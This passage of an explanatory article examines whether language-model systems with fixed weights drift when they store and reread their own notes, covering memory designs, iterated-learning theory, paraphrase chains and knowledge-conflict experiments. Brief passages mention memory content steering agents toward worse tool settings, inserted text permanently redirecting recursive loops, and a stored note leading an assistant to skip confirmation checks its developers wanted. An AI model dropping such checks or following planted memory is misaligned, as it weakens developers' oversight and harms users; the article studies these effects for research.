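# Do language models that store and reread their own text drift from their training data?

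## What does it mean for a model with fixed weights to drift from its training data?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces after a given input. The weights then stay fixed until the developers release a new version. Many systems built on such models still change from day to day, because they store text outside the model, add to it after each task and read from it before the next. A coding assistant may keep notes on a software project, and a personal assistant may keep a list of its user's preferences. The model itself writes much of this text. After months of reading its own notes, a system may give different answers from those the trained model would have given alone, and researchers call this change drift. Whether drift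 happens, in which direction and how fast are empirical questions, but answering them requires first defining what the outputs are supposed to have drifted from.

### How stored text reaches an answer

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It takes the question as input, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The capital of Peru is", it produces "Lima" because training raised that token's probability in that position, not because it looks up the answer in a stored list of facts. What a model can produce from its weights alone is called its parametric knowledge. The rest of the answer depends on the input, whose maximum length is called the context window.

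Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds documents to the input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, a search component fetched the five or ten best-matching passages, and a model with 400 million weights wrote an answer from the question and the passages. In one test, they asked who held each of 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, using a copy of Wikipedia from either date. With the matching copy, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the wrong copy, it named only 12% and 4% correctly, although the weights were the same. The weights also contributed to the answers. On a standard set of search questions, the system correctly answered 11.8% of those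 for which no fetched passage contained the answer.

People wrote those Wikipedia pages, but a memory system also lets the model write text that it can read later. In *MemGPT* (2023), by Packer, Wooders and colleagues, the model issues commands to save, search and edit text in outside storage. When a conversation fills about 70% of the context window, the software inserts a warning so that the model can save what it will need. When the window is full, the software removes a share of the messages, perhaps half, and the model writes a new summary from those messages and its previous summary. Part of the text left in the window has therefore been summarized more than once. The removed messages stay in storage, and the model can still search for them.

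### One turn of the cycle

Suppose an agent, a model that can act by running commands or calling other software, receives the task of repairing a failing program. The system first searches the store for entries that resemble the task and places them in the input. The model reads the task and the entries and produces a repair. Then comes an outcome: the tests pass or fail, a user complains, or nothing comes back at all. Finally the system writes to the store, perhaps a log of the attempt, perhaps a lesson the model draws from it. The next task starts with the altered store. Two lines express the whole cycle:

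y ~ p(y | x, R(x, M_t))

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x, y, outcome)

Here x is the task, t counts the tasks so far, and M_t is everything in the store when task t begins. The retrieval rule R selects the text R(x, M_t) from the store. The weights turn the task and the selected text into p, a probability for every possible output, and ~ means that the output y is drawn at random from those probabilities. The update rule U produces the next store, M_{t+1}. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) writes the update almost identically, but combines task, action and feedback into one term for experience and has a separate term for the policy for what to keep.

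Because the weights do not change, p is the same function at the first task and the five-hundredth. If the system receives the same x at both times and the retrieval rule stays the same, any difference between the two sets of probabilities must come from M_t. Single answers can differ even when the probabilities are the same, since each is a random draw. A memory loop therefore differs from retraining a model on its own text, which changes p itself and can lead to the loss of diversity called model collapse.

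In many systems, the update rule U prompts the same model to write the note. The note is then also a draw from p, so it carries the model's prior, which is what the model tends to say before it sees any evidence. Anything other than the prior enters mainly through outcomes. The loop is closed if the store holds only the model's own text and nothing new arrives from outside.

Fixed weights do not, in general, keep a model's behaviour close to what training produced. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory it could read and write, without changing its weights, and showed that the combination can exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program. The construction needs specially designed prompts, so it shows what is possible in principle and is little guide to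 what an assistant that keeps notes will do by accident. But the result means that any limit on drift has to come from what the memory contains and how the model responds to it.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides what shapes an agent's behaviour into five layers: pretraining on raw text, post-training (the later stage that makes a model helpful and cautious), a written self-description, memory, and any weight changes made during use. It defines total drift as a weighted sum of how far each layer has moved. With fixed weights, the distances for pretraining, post-training and weight changes are zero. The self-description is a file that the agent reads at each session, and if the agent is allowed to edit that file, it belongs in M_t.

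### What the store contains

A system can change its store in three ways: by appending an entry, rewriting one in place, or deleting one. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines these, along with reading, as the basic operations of any agent memory. A store that only grows keeps every mistake, and a stale entry still competes with its correction in every search. Rewriting avoids this buildup, but unless the system keeps old versions, it destroys the earlier wording and nobody can later check the new text against it. Even after a record is deleted, a summary made from it can remain, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out.

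The entries are either raw records or distilled notes. A raw record logs the actions, observations and outcome of one task. A distilled note is a rule, summary, skill or lesson that the model infers from such records, in a step called consolidation. For example, a raw record might log that three date tests failed, that the agent changed the time-zone setting and that all three then passed. The distilled note might read "date failures come from the time-zone setting". The note is shorter and easier to apply, but it generalises from a single case and leaves out the details of that case. A raw record also contains model-written text, since it includes the agent's own actions, but it contains test results that the model did not invent.

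The designs that set this pattern date from 2023. In *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), an agent attempted a task, received a score, wrote a short account of what went wrong and read that account before trying again. Its memory usually held one to three of these accounts. *Generative Agents* (2023) populated a simulated village with characters who each kept a running list of observations. The system retrieved entries based on their recency, importance and relevance. Two or three times a simulated day, the model read a character's 100 latest entries and wrote "reflections", general conclusions that went into the same list with pointers to the evidence. Later reflections could build on earlier ones. In *MemGPT*, which followed in October, the model managed its own storage.

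Among these designs, the one in *Lift Yourself Up* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) bears most directly on drift. They took a translation system that consulted similar human translations and gave it its own best translation to consult instead. This new memory was much closer to the correct answer than the old one, yet quality did not improve. The system scored 58.43 with the new memory and 58.58 with the old one on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference on a 100-point scale. They explain that the words the new memory added were mostly ones the system was already confident of producing, so rereading them gave it no new information. Quality improved once a second component, trained against human references, supplied useful information by selecting which of many candidate outputs to feed back.

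### Drift from what?

The most direct comparison is with the no-memory baseline, p(y | x, nothing), which is the same model on the same task with an empty store. One can also compare the outputs with the facts, or with the conduct the developers intended, such as asking before deleting files or admitting uncertainty.

A model can easily move away from one of these baselines without moving away from the others. If a model whose training ended in 2016 reads a 2018 encyclopedia, its answers about heads of government move away from its no-memory behaviour and toward the facts. With an empty store, the same model does not drift from its no-memory behaviour, but its answers become more outdated each year. An assistant that stores the note "this user dislikes confirmation questions" may still get every fact right but drop a check that its developers wanted it to keep. Readers therefore cannot tell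 whether anything went wrong if they are told only that an agent "drifted".

A model's drift from its training data is best measured against a no-memory baseline, which is the model's output when its store is empty. Nobody can compare an answer with the training data directly, because the data run to trillions of tokens and contradict themselves on most subjects worth asking about. But the data and the training method together determine the weights, and the effect of the weights is clearest when the model has no stored text to read, so the baseline is the best available record of what training instilled.

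It is an imperfect record, because post-training has already moved the model away from the raw text. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) measures this gap by taking the token that the finished model ranks first at each position and checking its rank in the base model, the version that has only been through pretraining. A rank below third counts as a shift. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) follows one model through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, and finds that the gap widens throughout, increasingly in a small subset of tokens. Post-training also makes the model's output less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces this loss across 13 versions of the open Olmo 3 models and finds that it lies in the weights and that its size depends on both the post-training data and the method.

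If a store full of human writing restored some of the variety that post-training removed, the outputs would move back toward the raw training text, but this change would count as drift in a comparison with the no-memory baseline. For most purposes that is right, since the finished model is the one that developers tested and released. Still, measuring drift from what training instilled is not the same as measuring it from the training data.

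### Measuring it

Take one question with three possible answers, A, B and C. Without memory the model gives them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With its store attached the probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The total variation distance adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

½ (|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.1|) = 0.3

The scale runs from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no overlap). A value of 0.3 means that at least 30 of every 100 answers would have to change for one pattern to match the other.

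The distance doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. If A is correct, accuracy has fallen from 70% to 40%. If B is correct, it has risen from 20% to 50%. If C is correct, it stays at 10%, and comparing scores alone would reveal no drift. Accuracy difference is still the most common measure because it only requires marking answers right or wrong. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* defines it as performance with the accumulated store minus performance after a reset, and calls for the same model, tools, input length and computing budget in both cases. Otherwise, a gain may come from longer inputs or extra computation.

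Another measure is how often the answer changes when the model has memory. In this example, an answer drawn with memory differs from one drawn without it 61% of the time. But two answers drawn without memory already differ 46% of the time, so only the excess of 15 percentage points is evidence of memory's effect.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, included a control of this kind. They gave eight models 105 professional tasks that required filling in the settings of a software tool. Each model did the tasks with no memory, with neutral memories about the user's private life, and with memories that revealed an irrelevant trait such as impatience or thrift. The experiment measured how often critical settings moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. For instance, a model with a memory that the user skims novels might choose a quick check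 of a product catalogue when the task required a thorough one. The rate was 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories, depending on the model, and 0.38 to 0.83 with trait memories. The neutral condition separates the effect of the memories' content from the effect of extra text. The high figures are a worst case, because the procedure that generated the scenarios kept revising them to make the effect as large as possible. The memories also described a user rather than the model's own past work.

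A low rate of outdated answers can also be misleading. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) measures how often a system answers with a particular outdated value. The model without memory and two of the memory systems have low rates, but only because 60–94% of their answers fall outside the set of plausible options.

Long texts have no short list of answers to count, so researchers compare distributions of tokens instead. They often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their average and also runs from 0 to 1 when the logarithms are in base 2. In the three-answer example it is about 0.08, so its values are not interchangeable with those of total variation. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) applies it to pooled token counts from medical language models before and after further training, and treats the result as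 a sign of changed surface wording only. The same caution applies to memory, because a store of terse notes may make a model's prose terser, which would shift the token counts a lot even if every recommendation stayed the same.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use the word drift for something else again. Their paper proposes a set of safeguards called the Stability and Safety Governed Memory framework, or SSGM, and defines memory drift as the gradual departure of an agent's stored knowledge from the truth. Their example is a user who likes mildly spicy food. After one rewriting the note reads "likes spicy food", after another "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends by suggesting ghost pepper wings. They distinguish this semantic drift from procedural drift, in which an agent entrenches a poor way of working, and from goal drift, in which biases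 in the store pull it away from its original instructions. For semantic drift they give a formula:

δ(M_T, K_true) = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K_true))

M_T is the store after T updates, and K_true is an ideal record of the truth, which in practice would be an unaltered log of the original observations. E is an embedding model, a program that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The function sim is the cosine similarity of two lists, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A δ of zero therefore means that the embeddings of the store and the log point in the same direction. This may not show that the store is accurate, since an embedding can place "mildly spicy" and "very spicy" near each other because they are close in topic and wording, even though the difference matters to a cook. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment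 that tests the measure.

The formula also does not include the model's output, y. It compares a store with a log, and a store can contain serious errors that don't affect what the model does, because a search may never return the bad entry or the model may read it and ignore it. An accurate note, such as a true statement about a user's impatience, can also change a decision it should not affect. In the notation of the cycle, δ tracks M_t, while drift from the no-memory baseline is a change in p(y | x, R(x, M_t)). Measuring that drift requires running the model with and without the store.

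## What happens when a model repeatedly reads and rewrites its own text?

The simplest case is a closed loop, in which a model reads only its own earlier text. Cognitive scientists worked out where such loops lead long before language models had memory, because human languages pass through a similar one. Every child learns to speak from people who learned the same way. Researchers call this process iterated learning.

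### Why a chain of learners returns to its prior

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed a chain of idealised learners. Each learner reads some sentences, infers which language produced them, and writes new sentences for the next. All learners have the same prior P(h), the probability they give each language h before reading anything. After reading data d, a learner multiplies each language's prior by P(d | h), the probability that a speaker of that language would have produced d. These products, rescaled to sum to 1, are the posterior probabilities P(h | d), and the learner picks a language at random with those probabilities.

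Griffiths and Kalish proved that the starting language eventually stops mattering. Far enough down the chain, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability. The core of the proof starts from the assumption that at some point in the chain the languages already occur with their prior probabilities.

1. A learner then writes the data d with probability P(d), which is the sum of P(d | h) P(h) over all languages.
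2. The next learner reads d and picks language h′ with probability P(h′ | d) = P(d | h′) P(h′) / P(d).
3. Multiplying these two probabilities cancels P(d), so the chance that d appears and leads to h′ is P(d | h′) P(h′).
4. Adding this up over all the data the learner could have read gives P(h′), because the probabilities P(d | h′) sum to 1.

The languages therefore still occur with their prior probabilities one step later, and at every step after that. A chain that starts from a different distribution approaches this one if misunderstandings can eventually turn any language into any other. The gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step, because the sentences that started the chain enter it only once, while the prior affects every learner. If no misunderstanding is possible, the first language never changes, just as a note never changes if the system copies it word for word.

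The result applies to a memory loop if each time the model reads its stored text counts as a separate "learner". The stored text is the data, and the prior is what the model learned in training. The proof requires all learners to share a prior, which they do here because the model's weights are fixed.

If learners always pick the most probable language instead of drawing one at random, the chain still favours languages with a high prior but no longer reproduces the prior. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages that give the same answer for some objects and different answers for others. With a prior of 0.6 for one language, agreement on half of all objects and a 5% rate of speaking errors, learners who draw at random end up speaking the favoured language 60% of the time. By their formulas, learners who always pick the more probable language speak it about 95% of the time,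 and would do so for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95.

### Three stores worked out in numbers

Suppose a model repeatedly answers one question with either A or B and stores every answer. The eventual mix of A and B in the store depends on whether old answers stay in it and on how the model chooses new ones.

Take first a store that the system overwrites. Training has left the model with no preference between A and B, and it holds that view as firmly as if it had already seen two of each. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(2,2). In each round the model reads 16 of its own answers, of which a share s are A, and writes 16 new ones that replace them. The expected new share, meaning the average over many runs, is

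(2 + 16s) / (4 + 16) = 0.1 + 0.8s

Starting from 0.9, the expected share of A falls to 0.82 after one round, 0.63 after five and 0.54 after ten. It approaches 0.5, the average of the prior, and the original evidence for A disappears. Single runs keep fluctuating around 0.5 instead of settling there, with a standard deviation of about 0.20 if the model draws each of the 16 answers separately. The drift is slower when the model reads more answers. The distance to 0.5 halves about every three rounds with 16 answers, and would halve about every 28 rounds with 160.

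Now suppose the system appends each new answer and deletes nothing. The store starts with three As and one B, and the model answers in proportion to the store's contents. With probability 3/4 it writes another A, which raises the share of As to 4/5. With probability 1/4 it writes a B, which lowers the share to 3/5. The average is still 0.75, and the same calculation works at every later step, so the expected share stays constant. The share in a single run does change, mostly early on while the store is small, and each run settles at its own value. Across runs, these final values follow the distribution Beta(3,1), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.19. One run in eight ends with B in the majority by chance.

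If the model instead always gives the most likely answer, it writes A every time. The share of A rises from 0.75 to 0.93 after ten answers and to 0.99 after a hundred. The single B stays in the store but no longer affects the answers. Whichever answer starts in the majority takes over, even if that majority is two early mistakes against one correct note.

The calculations for these append stores left out the prior. A Beta(2,2) prior adds two As and two Bs to the counts, so the model that answers in proportion starts from five As and three Bs instead of three and one. It gives A with probability 0.625, and on average that probability stays the same as the store grows, so the prior pulls the answers toward 0.5 only once. For the model that always gives the most likely answer, a strong enough prior can overturn the evidence. If training favoured B by the equivalent of six observations to two,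 the totals would be seven for B and five for A. The model would write B each time, and after three rounds the store would hold four Bs and three As.

In all these cases, the closed loop pulls stored content toward what the model learned in training and away from the original evidence, and nothing in the loop pulls it toward the truth. The pull is complete if the system overwrites its notes and partial if it keeps them. Stored content can move away from training only through chance, outside input, or selection, in which something keeps some notes and discards others. In the append store, changes that arise by chance can remain permanently.

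Even a little outside input changes the result. If 4 of the 16 answers the overwriting model reads each round are fresh observations, and the true share of A is 0.9, the expected share of A settles at 0.7 instead of 0.5. Perfors and Navarro (2011) made the general point about languages in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*. They assumed that a language carries expectations about which things its speakers will meet, and that each learner meets a representative sample of those things. The chain of learners then converges to a mixture of the prior and the evidence from the world.

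They also tested this on people. Participants in chains of 20 learned made-up words for 36 squares that varied in size and colour, and each passed their version of the words to the next. When the squares fell into a small group and a large group, the words came to mark size. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the final languages matched a division by size at 0.70 and a division by colour at 0.08. When the squares fell into dark and light groups, the result reversed. Each condition had only two chains, but all moved in the predicted direction.

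### Why a closed loop gains no information

Let W be some fact about the world, such as the cause of a failing test, and let M₀ be a store that contains evidence about it. In a closed loop, the model produces M₁ from M₀, M₂ from M₁, and so on, with only its fixed weights and random draws added. Each store can depend on W only through the one before it. The amount of information a store carries about W, beyond what the weights already contain, can therefore stay the same or fall, but it can't rise:

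I(W; M_{t+1}) ≤ I(W; M_t)

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) gives a related version for repeated rewriting. If starting sentences are drawn using two different sets of probabilities, a round of rewriting can't make the two sets easier to tell apart. In the overwriting example, two stores with expected shares of 0.9 and 0.1 start 0.8 apart. After ten rounds they are 0.09 apart, and a reader could hardly guess which store started with which share.

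An append store keeps its original evidence, but the model can become overconfident if it counts its own text as new evidence. After reading three As and one B, the model with the Beta(2,2) prior has an estimate of 0.625 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Suppose it then adds 96 answers of its own and later treats them as observations. If their share of As is close to 0.625, the standard deviation falls to about 0.05, even though the model has observed nothing new. To avoid this, the system has to record which entries came from outside and which the model wrote itself.

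Rereading its own text can still help a model. A model can store the result of a long calculation and use it later, and a note can prompt it to use a fact that is in its weights but that it would not otherwise have brought up. In both cases, the weights and the store already implied the answer. But the model can't learn from this loop that a software library changed last week, or that its repair did not work.

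### Do language models behave like these learners?

The theory assumes that a model combines what it reads with its prior by Bayes' rule and then draws an answer at random. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, took this as a working hypothesis and used the chain to estimate GPT-4's priors. In one task, they gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, which became the man's current age in the next question. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. By their statistical test, the chains stopped changing after 2 rounds for lifespans and after 11 for the box-office takings of films.

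Some of the recovered priors were checked against separate judgements. GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein causes or prevents the activity of a gene, and a Bayesian model with the recovered prior predicted these estimates. Its predictions correlated with the estimates somewhat better than those of a model that assumed no preference (0.86 against 0.85 for causes, and 0.79 against 0.72 for prevention), although its average error for prevention was slightly worse. This weakly supports the idea that the chains had found GPT-4's real prior.

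In one of their experiments, GPT-4 was given ten coin flips and predicted how many of the next hundred would be heads, and the chains ended near 0% or 100% heads. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a simpler explanation than a prior that most coins land the same way nearly every time. If a model merely repeats the proportion it has just seen, seven heads in ten becomes a prediction of 70%, and the program draws the next ten flips from that. The number of heads moves up and down by chance until it reaches zero or ten, then stays there. A chain that starts at seven heads ends at all heads 70% of the time, regardless of the model's prior.

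They proposed a test that separates the two explanations. A model with a true prior should reach the same final distribution from every starting point, while the final distribution of a model that repeats proportions should depend on the start. Among the six models they tested on coins, GPT-4o-mini's final distribution depended on the start. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku ended around one half from every start, and Llama 3.1 70B ended at the low end. GPT-4o almost always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could not get stuck there. On the lifespan task, every model converged to similar values from every start. The same model can therefore follow the theory in one task and not in another, even when its answers are random draws.

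When a system with a memory loop overwrites its notes, two outcomes are possible. If the model has real expectations about a subject, such as lifespans, the notes move toward those expectations. If it only repeats the proportions in its notes, those proportions drift by chance toward one extreme, and the model's prior has little influence on which one.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the assumption behind the append store in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They showed a model some data, let it generate more data of the same kind, and checked whether its predictions had changed on average. A Bayesian learner's predictions should not, because its own guesses contain no evidence. This is the martingale property, and it is why the expected share in the append store stayed at 0.75.

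After 50 simulated coin flips, most models passed when they generated another 25, but violations became more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task about symptoms and disease in imaginary patients. Falck and colleagues call these changes "introspective hallucinations" because the model alters its predictions by querying itself. They suggest that small errors build up. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from Bayes' rule at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

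Real append stores may therefore drift on average even when the theory predicts they won't, and the theory doesn't predict the direction of that drift. The tests used simple data and models released up to 2024, so they are better evidence of how the theory's idealised assumptions can fail than of how fast a current assistant would drift.

### Experiments on repeated rewriting

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. The documents were 150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film scripts, each cut to between 100 and 200 words. After each round trip, a stronger model broke the English text into individual claims and checked how many of them the original document supported.

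Llama repeatedly translated one news item into Thai and back. The original item was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After 10 rounds, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because of a falling rock. After 100, the driver, the slabs and the blame were gone, and a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, followed by an explosion.

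Accuracy fell two and a half to five times as fast when text was translated through Thai as when it was translated through French, depending on the model and the type of text. In the hardest version, each round translated the text through four languages, using both models at random. Only 5.4% of the claims in the text still agreed with the original after 10 rounds, and 4% after 100, so nearly all of the damage came in the first 10 rounds.

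The temperature setting and the wording of the prompt also affected how much accuracy the text lost. In a translation test with French, Mohamed and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. With the temperature near zero, the text lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, but at a temperature of 1 it kept getting worse. A stricter instruction not to add, omit or change anything also slowed the loss. Repeated rephrasing within English damaged the text too, so translation can't be the only cause.

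These measurements show how far the text moved from the original, but not whether it moved toward wording that the models rate as more probable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured that directly in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*. They had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each round working from the last, and tracked perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Perplexity fell steadily and then levelled off, so the text became easier for the models to predict, as expected from the theory. In one example, "steamrolling the opposition" became "dominating the minority".

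The paraphrases also fell into a cycle of two, with each version resembling the one two rounds earlier. On a scale up to 1, this similarity averaged 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, which showed a weaker cycle. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, and returning to the wording before that input is an easy way to do so. When Wang and colleagues required each version to differ from the last two, the models cycled through three versions.

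Switching models or prompts did not break the cycle. Perplexity as measured by Llama 3 8B fell even when other models had written the paraphrases, so different models appear to favour some of the same wordings. But the design encouraged convergence, because at each round the researchers generated ten candidates and passed on the most probable. This makes the loop resemble the append store where the most likely answer takes over. The cycle weakened when they passed on a random candidate instead.

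Geng and colleagues had four models rephrase 450 opening sentences from books, scripts and news, each 50 times in a row. When the models always chose the most probable next token, most chains soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. For example, Qwen 2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models sampled the next token at random instead, the chains kept producing new sentences for much longer.

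They extended the random version to 500 rounds with GPT-4o-mini. Chains produced an average of 104 to 163 different sentences, depending on the type of text. In the last 50 rounds, 66–76% of the chains still produced a sentence that had not appeared before. Yet most chains kept returning to a core of about ten sentences, which made up an estimated 62–74% of their output. Since any difference in wording counted as a new sentence, much of the novelty could be trivial.

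The rewriting experiments support the predicted pull toward probable text, most strongly when a system favors the most likely output. They also show that random sampling keeps the text changing, which increases variety but reduced accuracy in the translation test. None of these loops gave the model an incentive to get details right. The small models in the translation test also probably lose details faster than the best current models would.

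### Loops that keep their history

In paraphrase chains, each version replaces the last, but many memory systems also keep the earlier text. Conversation is the simplest example, because each reply is added to the transcript. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. They converted each reply into an embedding and compared where the conversations ended up in embedding space.

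Conversations by different models started in the same region and then moved apart. For each of the eight models reported, the distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread among its own final replies. The pattern remained when the two copies had no assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. So the end of the conversation depended largely on the model, much as a chain of learners ends at the learners' prior. Ko and Geiping describe a more extreme case from a 2025 Anthropic report, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to a few repeated symbols.

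Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, compared three rules for updating the text a model rereads. GPT-4o-mini read its own output for 30 steps. Depending on the rule, the system appended each output to a transcript, replaced the old text with it, or arranged the text as a dialogue. Kaplanski inserted foreign text at one step and, at the end, grouped the outputs into clusters with similar embeddings.

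In the main append setting, two runs of the same prompt with no inserted text ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, which gives the chance baseline for the comparison. This fits the append store, in which identical starts lead to different final values. A single run that diverges after text is inserted is therefore weak evidence that the text caused the divergence.

Insertions were more likely to have a lasting effect when the system kept its full history. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion moved the run out of its original cluster, and kept it out until the end, in about 36% of cases. By then, the inserted text had usually dropped out of the window. With the full history, the rate passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75–80% at 1,500. Keeping less text makes a loop harder to redirect permanently, but this would apply to useful corrections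 as much as to harmful insertions.

Replacement gave the most misleading result. The inserted text changed the final cluster in nearly every run when the system wrote it over the existing text, but in only 12% to 32% of runs when the model read it for one step and the system did not store it. Most of the apparent change therefore came from the write operation rather than the model's response. For a memory system, the decision about what to store may matter more than anything the model reads once. Kaplanski's figures measure change rather than error, because clusters of embeddings do not show whether text is accurate.

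### How this differs from model collapse

Retraining a model on its own text changes its prior. In model collapse, rare words and ideas disappear first, and after enough rounds the outputs become narrow and inaccurate. A loop with fixed weights can't damage the model this way, so emptying the store fully restores the original behaviour.

The choice between replacing and accumulating matters in training too. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared models trained only on the previous generation's output with models trained on all the data so far, including the original human data. Errors grew with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed bounded when it accumulated. They proved this for a simple linear model, in which replacement adds the same amount of error every generation, so the total after ten generations is ten times the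 first generation's error. With accumulation, generation n adds only 1/n² of that amount, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

This supports keeping original evidence in a memory store, but the comparison is limited because training uses all the accumulated data together, while a memory system usually retrieves a few entries at a time. If it retrieves mostly the model's own text, the original records may not affect any answers even though they are still in the store.

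In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) connect retraining with iterated learning. They had Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, had that copy write the next 50,000, and continued for ten generations. Because every generation started from the same weights, changes could pass down the chain only through the text. This makes the experiment more like a store of text that a model repeatedly overwrites than most work on model collapse is.

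A score measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. It rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The language became more regular at first but later became poorer, so a test that lasted only three generations would have found an improvement.

Guo and colleagues then kept only 70% of the passages in each generation. The decline continued when they chose the passages at random, but the structure lasted when a larger, separate model chose the ones that best supported question answering, consistency checks and summaries. The larger model's selection helped because it added information the loop did not have. Test results or a user's corrections can help an agent's memory in the same way if the system uses them to decide which notes to keep.

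## When stored text contradicts what a model learned in training, which does it follow?

Stored text changes a model's answers only to the extent that the model follows it. If the model follows every note, its answers depend on the stored text and hardly at all on its training. The theory of iterated learning takes the strength of the prior as given, but researchers have to measure it in real models. They do this by giving a model text that contradicts an answer it produces on its own, a disagreement they call a knowledge conflict.

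### Two early experiments with opposite results

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names in passages. For example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. A model trained on search questions gave the swapped-in name about half the time at best. It still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and a model trained on questions about news did so up to 75% of the time. Many of the remaining answers matched neither name. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, reports that these models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time overall.

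Larger models more often gave the answer they had learned in training when the supplied passage contradicted it. Longpre and colleagues counted the answers that matched either the trained name or the name swapped into the passage, then calculated the trained name's share. On familiar questions, this share rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. But when the researchers added passages with swapped names to the training data, the share on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Training therefore affects how much a model relies on supplied text, as well as which facts it learns.

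Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result. They first asked a model a question with no documents and recorded its answer. Then they had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer, and used a separate program to check that the passage supported it. The model then chose between its own answer, the new one and "uncertain". When given only contradicting passages, ChatGPT usually followed them, keeping its trained answer in 3.7% of the cases where it picked one of the two. GPT-4 kept its answer in 8.9% of cases and Google's PaLM 2 in 15.8%. These figures come from PopQA, a set of questions about people, films and other named things. On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, one small model, Vicuna 7B, kept its answer 44.9% of the time.

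The quality of the passages explains much of the difference. Xie and colleagues also gave the same models passages with swapped names, and the models mostly kept their trained answers, as in the earlier work. One such passage said that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument. Swapping the name leaves other details that still suggest Washington, and a passage written from scratch doesn't contain such clues.

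A model's own notes are usually fluent and internally consistent, so they resemble the passages that models followed. The wording of a mistaken note may not look odd when the model reads it later.

### One document, a prior answer and an instruction

Jeripity Venkata argues that the older studies disagreed because they mixed three situations. In the simplest, the model sees one document and answers. In the second, the model's own answer also competes with the document. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use. The study tested all three on five models with 9,970 calls.

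The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The least viewed subjects had 27 to 373 views a month, and the most viewed had between about 2,900 and 492,000. For each question, a program chose a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one and put it in a confidently worded sentence. For example, the sentence about an obscure film directed by Gus Trikonis named David Nutter as the director.

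Each model first answered the question on its own. In the single-document condition, the prompt contained only the false sentence and then the question. Another condition added the model's first answer to the same message, with a remark that the model had said it earlier. The most demanding condition recreated a real conversation, with the model's first answer as its previous reply. The user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again.

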